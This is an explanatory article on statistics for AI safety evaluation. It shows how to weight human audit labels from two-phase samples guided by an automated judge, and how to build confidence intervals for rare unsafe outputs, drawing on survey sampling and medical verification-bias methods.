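# Weighting human safety labels from two-phase samples, and when a human audit can decide a safety evaluation

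## Why can the human labels not simply be counted?

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model produces output that a written policy forbids, such as instructions for a crime. Evaluators send the model thousands of prompts, and a second program sorts most of the outputs into safe and unsafe. People read some of the outputs as a check, and their verdicts are usually better evidence than the program's. But dividing the number of outputs that people called unsafe by the number they read usually gives a badly wrong answer, because of how the evaluators chose what people would read.

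### The judge and the people who check it

The sorting program is the *judge*: an automatic classifier, or another language model, that labels every output safe or unsafe. An output that the judge calls unsafe is *flagged*, and every other output is *unflagged*. In *SafeStart* (2026), one judge was Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta. It received the request and the model's answer, and the answer counted as unsafe if the classifier's reply began with the word "unsafe". Other evaluators put questions to a general-purpose model. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered two questions about every response: whether it declined the request, and whether it gave harmful content of practical use.

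A *human label* is the verdict, safe or unsafe, that trained people reach on an output under a written rubric. They judge the output, with the prompt as context. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese safety questions, bases its whole rubric on this point, because a plainly harmful question can meet a clean refusal, which is safe, while an indirect one can draw out an unsafe answer. The rubric also allows a third verdict, "disputed", for outputs that annotators cannot settle, but two verdicts are enough to show the sampling problem.

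There are too many responses for people to read them all. The *SafeStart* experiments produced 213,816 Llama Guard verdicts. Yang and colleagues collected 37,660 responses, and their three safety experts audited only subsets. An automated judge costs very little by comparison. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, ran 4,324 items through a new version of Jev, a commercial judge, for 14 US cents.

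Labels from model judges are not enough on their own because they can be wrong. On one set of responses that people had already labelled, Lee and colleagues found that Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful ones as safe with high confidence. Llama Guard 3, used as a second judge, missed 15 of the same 30, when it would have missed only about 3 if the two judges' errors were independent. In a later audit, people found ten harmful outputs that Jev had confidently passed, and none of the other language models the researchers tried as judges, including frontier models, caught more than one of them. Ten is a small number, but both results suggest that model judges tend to fail on the same outputs and that people are needed to find those failures.

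A common compromise is to measure how well the judge agrees with experts on a few convenient cases and, if agreement is high, to rely on the judge alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that agreement is uneven. In one study Kim cites, agreement between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kim instead keeps the human labels as the quantity of interest and uses the judge's labels, which are available for every output, as auxiliary information.

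### Why people read all of one pile and part of the other

Harmful outputs are usually rare. Yang and colleagues found unsafe rates between 0.93% and 3.35% across four models on plain queries. At a rate of 1%, a thousand random outputs contain about ten unsafe ones, so nearly everything the reviewers read is harmless. Evaluators can't ignore such a low rate, because, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out, harmful outputs that are rare for a "safe" model would still occur at the scale of deployment.

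Evaluators therefore use the judge's flags to decide which outputs people should label. The flagged outputs are few and many of them are unsafe, so it is worth labelling them all. The unflagged outputs are numerous and nearly all safe, but some are *misses*, which are unflagged outputs that people label unsafe. Misses can be found only among the unflagged outputs, so people label a random sample of those too. The same design is also used outside AI safety. In *TalkTag* (2026), a study of software that marks grammatical errors in transcribed speech, reviewers read all 854 utterances in which the software had marked an error, and a random 2,200 in which it had marked none, to estimate how many errors it had overlooked.

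The terms used here come from survey statistics. The *population* is the fixed set of all outputs that the evaluators want to describe. The *unsafe rate* is the share of the population that people would label unsafe if they could label all of it. A *stratum* is a group of cases sampled at one rate; here the flagged outputs form one stratum and the unflagged outputs the other. The *inclusion probability* of a case is its chance of receiving a human label, which is known from the sampling design. Statistics Canada's guideline *Sampling* states that every unit in a probability sample has a known inclusion probability greater than zero. It also advises that when a few large units account for much of a total, the sample should always include them. Flagged outputs are also always included, so their inclusion probability is 1.

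*Two-phase sampling* means taking a cheap measurement on every case, then an expensive one on a subset chosen with probabilities that depend on the cheap one. Kim calls it "two-stage", but *Stage vs phase* (2024), a blog post on survey design, distinguishes the two terms. A two-stage design picks clusters and then smaller units inside them, with probabilities fixed in advance. In a two-phase design, the second set of probabilities may depend on what was measured in the first phase. "Phase" is the better word here because nobody knows which outputs the judge will flag until it has run.

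The judge's verdict only guides sampling in this design. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use risk scores to choose which posts to examine, never as labels (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a model's confidence only to divide the population into strata. Its estimate is valid because it samples randomly within each stratum and weights the results by stratum size. A mediocre judge can therefore waste readers' time without biasing the estimate.

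### Three wrong answers

In an invented example, a model produces 10,000 outputs. The judge flags 400 of them, and people label all 400 and find 240 unsafe. People also label a random sample of 600 from the 9,600 unflagged outputs and find 3 unsafe.

| Stratum | Outputs | Human labels | Inclusion probability | Unsafe by human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 | 1 | 240 |
| Unflagged | 9,600 | 600 | 600/9,600 = 1/16 | 3 |
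| Both | 10,000 | 1,000 | | 243 |

The judge's own rate, 400 out of 10,000 or 4.0%, measures how often the judge raises a flag, not how often the model is unsafe. People overturned 160 of the flags, which is only 1.6% of the population but 40% of everything the judge flagged. The rate also leaves out every unsafe response the judge missed. False alarms raise the rate and misses lower it, so the two errors could cancel, but they may not. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry memories from one task to the next, the judge flagged 287 of 855 responses, or 33.6%. People labelled all 855, confirmed 175 of the flags and found 2 misses, which makes the human rate 20.7%. False alarms matter more as harm gets rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one item in a thousand breaks the policy, a labeller that wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand will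 be wrong in about half of its detections.

Of the 1,000 outputs that people labelled, 243 were unsafe, or 24.3%. This share does not estimate how often the model produces unsafe outputs, because the evaluators chose a sample rich in them. If they had labelled 1,600 unflagged outputs instead of 600, and found misses at the same rate of one in 200, they would have had 8 misses and 248 unsafe labels out of 2,000, or 12.4%. The share would have roughly halved with no change in the model. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that the proportions of its own labels do not estimate how often attacks succeed, because its audit of 240 responses deliberately over-represents cases on which automatic judges disagreed.

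The most defensible wrong answer divides the 240 confirmed flags by the population of 10,000, which gives 2.4%. It uses human labels and the right denominator, but it measures only the share of outputs that are both flagged and unsafe. If the human labels are correct, the unsafe rate cannot be lower than this, but it can easily be higher. Adding the 3 misses raises the figure only to 2.43%, because that sum treats the 9,000 outputs that nobody read as safe. The labels alone cannot rule out that all 9,000 are unsafe, which would make the rate 92.43%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* calls limits of this kind identification bounds, meaning the range of answers compatible with the observed labels when one assumes nothing about the rest. The top of that range is not credible because the 600 sampled outputs were drawn at random. Each represents sixteen unflagged outputs, so counting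 each miss sixteen times gives an estimate of 2.88%.

These differences can decide whether the model passes. If a developer sets the limit anywhere between 2.4% and 4.0%, the model passes on the confirmed flags but fails on the judge's own rate.

### Verification bias

Researchers in diagnostic medicine faced this problem long before anyone audited a language model. To measure a screening test's accuracy, they compare its results with those of a definitive test, which is often invasive or expensive. Giving the definitive test to everyone may be impractical or unethical, so it goes mainly to patients who screened positive (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022, *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*). *Verification bias* is the error from analysing the patients who received the definitive test as if they represented everyone screened.

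Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan finds something abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a *sensitivity* (the share of true cases that a test detects) of 91%. But scaling 5 in 40 up to all 400 patients with normal scans gives 50 cases, and scaling 50 in 75 up to all 100 patients with abnormal scans gives about 67. By this estimate, the scan caught about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

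The raw labels also overstate how well the judge in the invented example performs. In those labels, the judge caught 240 of 243 unsafe outputs, nearly 99%. Counting each miss sixteen times lowers this to about 83%.

Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, describe a case even closer to AI evaluation, in which an algorithm sorts health records and people check some of them by hand. In their illustration, the algorithm marks 100 of 1,100 patients as having a condition, and reviewers check 50 marked and 50 unmarked records. They confirm 49 of the marked records and find 3 cases among the unmarked. The raw sensitivity is 0.942, and the corrected sensitivity is 0.620. These quantities are easy to confuse, and the article itself mistakenly gives the true prevalence as 0.091, which is the rate at which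 the algorithm marks patients (100 out of 1,100). The projected counts in its own table give 158 out of 1,100, or 14.4%.

Researchers have often failed to notice the bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and a later review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

The standard advice, which Day and colleagues repeat, is to verify a randomly selected share of the patients who screen negative. Their own prostate cancer trial shows how hard that can be. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three screening tests, only one had a biopsy, and he had it because software had detected a lesion on his scan. One man chosen for that reason cannot represent the other 220. Evaluators of language models can follow the advice more easily, because reading an unflagged output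 takes time and money but doesn't require an invasive procedure.

### What the labels estimate and what the estimate may decide

If the evaluators avoid all of these errors, they can get a sound estimate of the unsafe rate. Its soundness depends on the population, the random draw and the weights, but whether the estimate should settle anything depends on what the evaluators committed to do with the result.

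In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety study, the human audit was carefully sampled but had no power to decide the result. After the experiments, the researchers drew 185 of 6,830 eligible responses at random within 36 strata, and two annotators labelled them without seeing the automatic labels. On whether a response was unsafe, the main judge matched the final human verdict in 178 of the 185 cases. The study's primary outcome nevertheless kept the automatic labels. The audit was a *supplementary check*, which researchers report and which may prompt further work, but no prior rule lets it change the decision. To make it a *formal endpoint*, they would have needed a rule, fixed before anyone saw the labels, under which the human result determined the conclusion. Conversely, a developer could commit in advance to a decision based on the raw share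 of 24.3%. That decision would then depend on how many unflagged outputs the evaluators were able to read.

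## How does weighting turn the labels into a population rate?

Counting each miss sixteen times in the invented example gives an unsafe rate of 2.88%. The sixteen comes from dividing each human label by the output's inclusion probability before adding up the results. This method works for any sampling design in which the evaluators know those probabilities.

### Why the weight is one over the inclusion probability

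Number the outputs from 1 to N, where N is 10,000. Let yᵢ be 1 if people would label output i unsafe and 0 if they would label it safe. Let πᵢ be the output's inclusion probability, and let Rᵢ be 1 if it receives a human label in this audit and 0 if it does not. The estimate of the unsafe rate is

(1/N) × Σ Rᵢyᵢ/πᵢ

where Σ means a sum over all N outputs. Evaluators can compute this without knowing yᵢ for the outputs that nobody read, because Rᵢ is 0 for those and the term vanishes. Statisticians call it the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. It is the basic form of *inverse-probability weighting* (IPW), which counts each labelled case as 1 divided by its inclusion probability.

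The proof treats the labels yᵢ as fixed and only the selection Rᵢ as random. Rᵢ is 1 with probability πᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its average over all the samples the evaluators might have drawn is πᵢ. The average of Rᵢyᵢ/πᵢ is therefore πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ, which is yᵢ. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the draws depend on one another, so the average of the estimate is (1/N) × Σ yᵢ. This equals the unsafe rate, which makes the estimate *unbiased*.

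In the encyclopedia article *Sampling from Finite Populations*, Montaquila and Kalton start from the requirement that each case count once on average and derive the weight from it. A case that enters the sample with probability πᵢ counts w times if it is sampled and zero times if it is not, so its average count is πᵢ × w + (1 − πᵢ) × 0. Setting this equal to 1 gives w = 1/πᵢ.

The proof holds only if every πᵢ is above zero, because no weight can make an output count once on average if it has no chance of receiving a human label. An audit that covers only flagged outputs fails this condition, and its estimate would be 2.4% however many harmful outputs the judge missed. The proof also requires the evaluators to use the probabilities with which they actually drew the sample. It does not depend on how good the judge is or where the harmful outputs lie.

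In the example, the weights are 1 for flagged outputs and 16 for unflagged ones, so the estimated number of unsafe outputs is 240 × 1 + 3 × 16 = 288, or 2.88% of 10,000. A *stratified mean*, which averages the rates in the two strata according to their size, gives the same figure. The flagged 4% of outputs, with an unsafe rate of 60%, contribute 2.4%, and the unflagged 96%, with a rate of 0.5%, contribute 0.48%. *Unequal probability sampling*, a chapter on survey methods, proves that the inclusion probabilities of the whole population add up to the expected sample size. Evaluators can use this result to check their code, and here the sum is 400 × 1 + 9,600 × 1/16 = 1,000, which matches the sample size.

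An unbiased procedure is right on average, but any single estimate can be wrong. Suppose the population contains 40 misses. A sample of 600 unflagged outputs will then contain 2.5 of them on average, and weighting each by 16 gives 40. Any one sample contains a whole number of misses, so the evaluators might find two and estimate 32, or find three and estimate 48. Occasionally they will find none and estimate zero.

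### When the number of labels is left to chance

There is a second version of the estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

(Σ Rᵢyᵢ/πᵢ) ÷ (Σ Rᵢ/πᵢ)

This is the Hájek estimator, a kind of *ratio estimator*. In the example, the weights add up to 400 + 600 × 16 = 10,000, which is N, so the two versions agree. They always agree when the evaluators fix the number of labels in each stratum and draw them at random within it.

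The total of the weights can differ from the number of outputs when each output is sampled independently. Suppose that outputs arrive continuously and a program sends each unflagged one to a reader with probability 1/16. The readers will receive 600 on average, but the number will typically be off by about 24. Suppose they receive 640 and find 3 misses. The weights then add up to 400 + 640 × 16 = 10,640, although there are only 10,000 outputs.

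| Estimator | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz–Thompson | 2.88% | 103.52% | 106.40% |
| Hájek | 2.71% | 97.29% | 100.00% |

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the safe share falls outside the possible range of 0% to 100%. The estimator is still unbiased, because samples of 560 would err just as far in the other direction. The Hájek estimates always add up to 100%, but they have a small bias because they are ratios of two random quantities. This bias shrinks as the sample grows.

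For the unsafe rate, though, the simple Hájek estimate is not an improvement here. All of the excess weight comes from the unflagged stratum, but dividing by 10,640 also shrinks the contribution of the 240 confirmed flags, which people counted exactly. It is better to apply the ratio only to the unflagged stratum, where the number of labels is random. 3/640 of the 9,600 unflagged outputs is 45, and adding the 240 confirmed flags gives an estimate of 285 unsafe outputs, or 2.85%.

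A bad design can do much more damage than this. Rao (2005), in *Interplay Between Sample Survey Theory and Practice*, recounts an example about circus elephants that the statistician Debabrata Basu published in 1971. Basu's inclusion probabilities were unrelated to the quantity he wanted to estimate, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimates were absurd. Dennis Lindley, a prominent Bayesian, concluded that the example destroyed the whole theory of inference from random selection. Rao calls this conclusion unfortunate, because the theory's founders had stated the conditions for using the estimator properly, and Hájek proposed an alternative for bad designs, also in 1971. Rao seems to be right. An unbiased estimator can still be useless if a case with a large value has a tiny chance of selection, because the case's weighted value dominates the estimate on the rare occasions when it is sampled.

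### Precision and recall of the judge

The same weights can be used to estimate the judge's precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that people label unsafe. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of unsafe outputs that the judge flagged.

Precision is 240/400, or 60%, with or without weights, because every output in that fraction is flagged and has the same weight, which cancels. The weight would still cancel if the readers had labelled only a random 200 of the flagged outputs and found 120 unsafe. Each label would then have a weight of 2, and the weighted fraction, 240/400, would equal the unweighted one, 120/200.

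Recall mixes the strata because its numerator contains only flagged outputs, while its denominator contains every unsafe output, including the misses. The weights therefore no longer cancel, and recall is 240/288, or 83.3%, instead of the 98.8% in the raw labels. The weighted figure is sensitive to small changes in the number of misses. It would be 88.2% with two misses in the sample and 75% with five.

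Raw labels can also understate a judge's performance. *Specificity* is the share of safe outputs that the judge leaves unflagged. In the raw labels, 597 of 757 safe outputs are unflagged, so specificity appears to be 78.9%. With weights, the 597 become 9,552 and the total becomes 9,712, so specificity is 98.4%. The judge misses about one unsafe output in six and rarely flags a safe one, but the raw labels make it look as if it catches nearly every unsafe output and often flags safe ones.

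Bhasin and colleagues point out that precision also stays valid when reviewers choose health records by an algorithm's verdict, as does the share of negative verdicts that are correct. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* adds that precision is unbiased only if the choice of cases depends on nothing but the test result. If the readers had time for half of the flagged outputs and picked the most alarming ones, their raw precision would be too high.

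### Where the sampling error comes from

A single miss among the 9,600 unflagged outputs adds 16 to the estimated count with probability 1/16 and 0 otherwise. Its average contribution is 1, as it should be. The *variance* of this contribution, meaning the average squared distance from that average, is 15. For any unsafe output, the variance is (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ.

This quantity is zero for a flagged output because πᵢ = 1. People are certain to read the output, so it contributes the same amount to the estimate in every possible sample. Safe outputs always contribute zero. All of the sampling error therefore comes from the misses. If the draws were independent, the variance of the estimated count would be 15 times the number of misses in the population.

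The draws are not quite independent, because the evaluators fix the sample at 600 and each output they draw leaves slightly less room for the others. The general formula that Montaquila and Kalton give allows for this. Write πᵢⱼ for the probability that outputs i and j both enter the sample. The variance of the estimated count is

Σᵢ yᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ + 2 Σᵢ Σⱼ﹥ᵢ yᵢyⱼ(πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ)/(πᵢπⱼ)

The second sum runs over pairs. If either output in a pair is flagged, πᵢⱼ equals πᵢπⱼ and the term is zero. For two unflagged outputs, πᵢⱼ is (600 × 599)/(9,600 × 9,599), a little less than 1/16 squared, so the term is slightly negative. With M misses in the population, everything simplifies to

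15 × M × (9,600 − M)/9,599

The evaluators do not know M, so they substitute their estimate of 48, which gives a variance of about 716. Its square root, the *standard error*, is about 27 outputs, or 0.27 percentage points. The standard error measures the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. With only three observed misses it is a rough guide, so the evaluators need interval methods made for small counts.

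A simple random sample of 1,000 from all 10,000 outputs would have had a standard error of about 0.50 points, and the readers would have had to label roughly 2,800 outputs to reduce it to 0.27. Using the judge to guide the sampling avoids this extra labelling, provided the judge is reasonably good. If the judge had missed only 12 unsafe outputs instead of 48, the same number of labels would have given a standard error of about 0.13 points. Reading more unflagged outputs also helps, and a sample of 1,200 of them would reduce the weight to 8 and the standard error to 0.18 points. Reading the flagged outputs a second time would not reduce the standard error, although it might catch labelling mistakes.

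The gain disappears when evaluators reuse the labels to measure something unrelated to the flags. Rao gives the example of a survey that selects farms by size and also uses the sample to estimate the number of poultry. Suppose that 10% of the model's outputs in each stratum contain a spelling mistake. The audit's 1,000 labels would estimate that share less precisely than a simple random sample of the same size, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points rather than 0.9.

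The variance formula also explains why the evaluators should draw the sample with random numbers. Suppose they instead sorted the unflagged outputs, picked a random starting point among the first sixteen, and then took every sixteenth. Each output would still have a 1/16 chance of selection, so the estimate would stay unbiased. But neighbouring outputs could never enter the sample together, so πᵢⱼ would be zero for them, and Montaquila and Kalton warn that nobody can then estimate the variance without further assumptions. The statistician Jerzy Neyman described a worse case in a lecture, *Statistical Problems in Social and Economic Research*. Researchers sampled village houses by taking every fifth or tenth number, and discovered afterwards that house number 1 always belonged to the squire. A log of model outputs may well have a similar pattern, for instance if every sixteenth entry comes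 from the same prompt template.

### If the outputs are a sample of future behaviour

So far the 10,000 outputs have been the whole population, which is right if the question is how many of these particular outputs are unsafe. But developers often want to know how the model will behave after release, and for that question the 10,000 outputs are themselves a sample. The statistician William Cochran argued in 1939 that survey populations in general should be treated as samples. In a passage Rao quotes, he called it "far removed from reality" to regard a population as a fixed batch of numbers.

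Under this view, the estimate has a second source of error because the model could have produced a different 10,000 outputs. If each output is an independent draw, this adds p(1 − p)/N to the variance of the estimated rate, where p is the long-run unsafe rate. With p at 2.88%, this term alone gives a standard error of 0.17 points. Variances add, so the total standard error rises from 0.27 to about 0.32 points. The flagged stratum now contributes error too, because another 10,000 outputs might contain 380 flags or 420. Kim splits the variance the same way for judge-assisted evaluations, into a term that would remain even if people labelled every output and a penalty for the outputs they did not label. Labelling more of the existing outputs reduces only the penalty.

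Assuming independence can understate the error, because evaluators often send each prompt to the model many times, and answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Survey statisticians call such a group of answers a *cluster*. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are 20 answers to each of 500 prompts, and the correlation between the labels of two answers to the same prompt is 0.2. The variance from producing the outputs is then larger by a factor of about 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, and the total standard error is about 0.45 points. The fixed-population figure of 0.27 is far too small to describe the uncertainty about the model's future outputs. Even the 0.45 figure assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the 500.

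### From Neyman to Begg and Greenes

In Neyman's 1938 paper on two-phase sampling, as Rao describes it, the population is too large to measure in full even by a cheap method, so the first phase is itself a sample and the sizes of the strata are estimates. Neyman worked out how large the sample in each phase should be to minimize the variance for a given budget. In a safety audit, the judge usually costs so little that it can label every output, so the evaluators know the exact number of flags, which here is 400. If they treat those outputs as a sample of future behaviour, the sizes of the strata are estimates again, as in Neyman's paper.

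In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson developed a theory for arbitrary inclusion probabilities and distinguished several classes of unbiased estimator. Rao notes that in the class where each case's weight depends only on the case itself, weighting by 1/πᵢ is the only unbiased choice. Rao also points out that R. D. Narain found the same estimator a year before Horvitz and Thompson, and thinks it should carry Narain's name as well.

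Medical statisticians encountered this problem as verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes the correction as applying the disease rate among verified patients to the unverified patients with the same test result, much as in Cronin and Vickers's biopsy example. In the invented example, 3 of the 600 labelled unflagged outputs are unsafe. Applying that share to the 9,000 unread ones gives 45 more, for a total of 48. Weighting gives the same total, 3 × 16, because filling in the missing labels and weighting up the observed ones are the same calculation here.

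Researchers can do this equally well with explicit weights. In a small example from *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, doctors verified 109 of the 111 patients with a particular pair of test results and found disease in 8. Multiplying 8 by 111/109 gives an estimate of 8.15 patients with disease among all 111. The method also extends to several tests at once, and Day and colleagues describe a version for three. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) proposes two new resampling methods because an earlier one, though nearly unbiased, had larger standard errors than competing methods.

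Begg and Greenes have to assume that, among patients with the same test results and other recorded information, verification is unrelated to whether the patient is ill. Evaluators planning an audit make the corresponding assumption true by using random numbers to choose which outputs to audit.

### Weighting 2,331 women in Andhra Pradesh

A study of cervical screening in southern India shows both situations. Gravitt, Paul and colleagues (*Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, 2010) invited 5,603 eligible women from villages near Hyderabad, and 2,331 completed the screening. Each received three tests: a Pap smear, a DNA test for human papillomavirus (HPV), and VIA, in which a doctor looks at the cervix after applying acetic acid. The definitive diagnosis required a *colposcopy*, a magnified examination, and a biopsy if anything looked suspicious.

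At least one test was positive for 733 women, and the researchers wanted all of them to have a colposcopy. To find cases that the tests had missed, they also assigned a random 20% of everyone screened, 455 women, to have one on the day of screening whatever their results. This random group included 304 of the 1,598 women in the cohort who were negative on all three tests. In a safety audit, the 733 would be the flagged cases and the 304 would be the random sample of the unflagged.

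Of the 582 screen-positive women outside the random group, 256 did not come back for the colposcopy. Another 106 women, across both groups, had a suspicious finding but refused the biopsy. In total, 781 women had a colposcopy, and about 670 of those had a complete diagnosis (670 in the article's methods, 675 in its results). The researchers found 19 cases of CIN2+ (precancerous changes of at least grade 2, or cancer).

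They weighted in two steps, separately within each of the eight possible combinations of test results. They first weighted the women with a complete diagnosis to represent all 781 who had a colposcopy, then weighted those 781 to represent all 2,331. A woman's final weight is the product of the weights from the two steps, just as her overall chance of a complete diagnosis is the product of her chances of getting through each phase. The second step alone gives a weight of about 5.3 (1,598/304) to women who were negative on every test, but an average of only about 1.5 to screen-positive women.

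| Test, for CIN2+ | Sensitivity, unweighted | Sensitivity, weighted | Specificity, unweighted | Specificity, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPV DNA | 84.2% | 61.2% | 81.3% | 90.9% |
| Pap smear | 63.2% | 46.5% | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| VIA | 26.3% | 16.7% | 76.4% | 87.4% |

Sensitivity fell and specificity rose for all three tests, as in the invented example. The ranking of the tests did not change. But the correction depends heavily on very few women, since only one of the 304 screen-negative women had CIN2+.

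That gives a single wrong diagnosis a large effect on the estimate. The HPV test missed three cases, all grade 2. Two of those three women also tested negative for 37 types of the virus in a more detailed analysis. Gravitt and colleagues suspect that these two did not have true precancer, and they note that weighting magnifies such errors. In the invented safety audit, mislabelling one harmless output among the 600 as unsafe would add 16 outputs, or 0.16 points, to the estimate.

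The study's weighted prevalence is less trustworthy than its sensitivities. The researchers report that 3.8% of all eligible women had CIN2+, but only 2.8% of the fully diagnosed women had it. Screen-positive women were overrepresented in that group, so weighting should have lowered the figure. The weighted sensitivities and specificities, together with the share of women positive on each test, imply a prevalence of around 2%. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate may be too high and attribute this to having too few cases to divide the strata further by age and other risk factors.

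The weights depend partly on random assignment and partly on an assumption. Random assignment set the screen-negative women's chance of a colposcopy, so the unbiasedness proof covers that step. The researchers had to assume that women who stayed away or refused a biopsy were ill as often as women with the same test results who accepted, because no random draw guaranteed it. A safety audit has the same problem if its readers skip some of the outputs they receive.

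When the researchers counted only grade 3 changes and cancer, 11 cases remained, and the HPV test had caught all of them. Zero misses stay zero under any weights, so the test's sensitivity was 100% both before and after weighting, but the unweighted confidence interval ran from 71.5% to 100%.

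## How uncertain is the rate when misses are rare?

All of the sampling error in the estimate of 288 unsafe outputs comes from three misses, each with a weight of 16. If the readers had drawn one fewer miss, the estimate would be 272, and with one more it would be 304.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which studies regressions that use labels from a language model, describes the same difficulty. The misses are spread thinly through the group that holds most of the data, so a random sample from that group contains mostly correct labels.

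The figure of 2.88% therefore needs an interval around it. A *95% confidence interval* comes from a procedure whose intervals are meant to contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The procedure's *coverage* is the share of samples in which they actually contain it.

### Why the usual interval fails

Most evaluators would start with the *Wald interval*, which can include impossible values when misses are rare. It is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error here is about 27 outputs, so the interval runs from about 235 to 341, even though people have already found 243 unsafe outputs. That count of 243 is the lower identification bound, which *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* distinguishes from a confidence interval because it involves no probability. For the unflagged outputs alone, the interval runs from about −4 to 100 misses. Kott, Andersson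 and Nerman (2001), in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*, remark that the Wald interval "may perversely include negative values".

Evaluators could cut the interval off at 243. The upper end is a more serious problem, because the Wald method computes the standard error from the same few misses as the estimate. A sample that happens to contain few misses therefore gives both a low estimate and a narrow interval. If the population contains 48 misses, about 19% of samples will contain one miss or none. The Wald interval ends at 46 misses when the sample contains one and has zero width when it contains none, so it excludes the true value in both cases. Overall, the interval contains the true value in only 81% of samples, and nearly all of its failures make the model look safer than it is.

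Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, found a milder version of this problem in simulated evaluations. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation in large samples.) With 100 questions and true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nominal 95% interval covered the truth 92.5% of the time. The invented audit does much worse, even though its 600 labels in the unflagged stratum exceed the few hundred in the title, because its precision depends on the number of misses and only three are expected. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the method is safe, and they seem right to.

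### Exact limits for three misses in 600

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal approximation. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible number of misses when every label has the same chance of being a miss. For 3 misses in 600 labels, the upper limit is 1.454%, the miss rate at which a sample of 600 would contain three or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.103%, the rate at which it would contain three or more only 2.5% of the time.

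Multiplying the interval's limits by 9,600 gives about 10 and 140 misses. Adding the 240 confirmed flags gives 250 to 380 unsafe outputs, or 2.5% to 3.8%. This interval extends 38 outputs below the estimate and 92 above it.

| Misses among the 600 | Estimated unsafe outputs | Wald interval | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 240 to 240 | 240 to 299 |
| 1 | 256 | 226 to 286 | 240 to 329 |
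| 2 | 272 | 229 to 315 | 244 to 355 |
| 3 | 288 | 235 to 341 | 250 to 380 |
| 4 | 304 | 243 to 365 | 257 to 403 |

Clopper–Pearson coverage is never below 95% when the binomial model holds, but it is often well above that, for example about 99% if the population contains 48 misses. Bowyer and colleagues consider the method too conservative and prefer either the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves well near zero, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. In the example, the Wilson interval runs from 256 to 380 and the Bayesian interval from 257 to 379. Their upper ends are almost identical to Clopper–Pearson's, so the choice matters little to anyone who mainly wants to know how bad the model could be.

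The binomial distribution is itself an approximation here, because it assumes that each draw leaves the population unchanged. The readers never label the same output twice, so every draw removes one output from the 9,600. The *hypergeometric distribution* describes this exactly. If M of the 9,600 unflagged outputs are misses, the probability that a sample of 600 contains x of them is

C(M, x) × C(9,600 − M, 600 − x) ÷ C(9,600, 600)

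where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluators try each whole number M in turn and keep those for which three misses would not be a surprisingly low or high count. This leaves 11 to 136 misses, or 251 to 376 unsafe outputs in all. The gain is small because the readers sampled only a sixteenth of the stratum. If they had labelled half of it, the binomial interval would be roughly 40% wider than necessary. The hypergeometric limits also never fall below the number of misses already found, which Clopper–Pearson's can do by a fraction, as in the row for one miss.

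Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021) shorten these intervals further in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*. For each M, they find the smallest range of sample counts that has at least 95% probability, without requiring equal probability in the two tails. Their interval then contains every M whose range includes the observed count, after an adjustment that prevents gaps. These intervals have the smallest possible average size, and the authors provide free software to compute them.

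Adding 240 to both limits works only because people read every flagged output. If they had read only a sample of the flagged outputs, both strata would contribute sampling error, and a single binomial could not describe the total. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998) introduced a general approximation for such cases, now known as the Korn–Graubard interval. It applies the Clopper–Pearson formula to the *effective sample size*, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. The CDC, the US public health agency, uses the width of this interval, among other criteria, to decide which health statistics are too unreliable to publish, and reports that the method performs well for proportions near zero.

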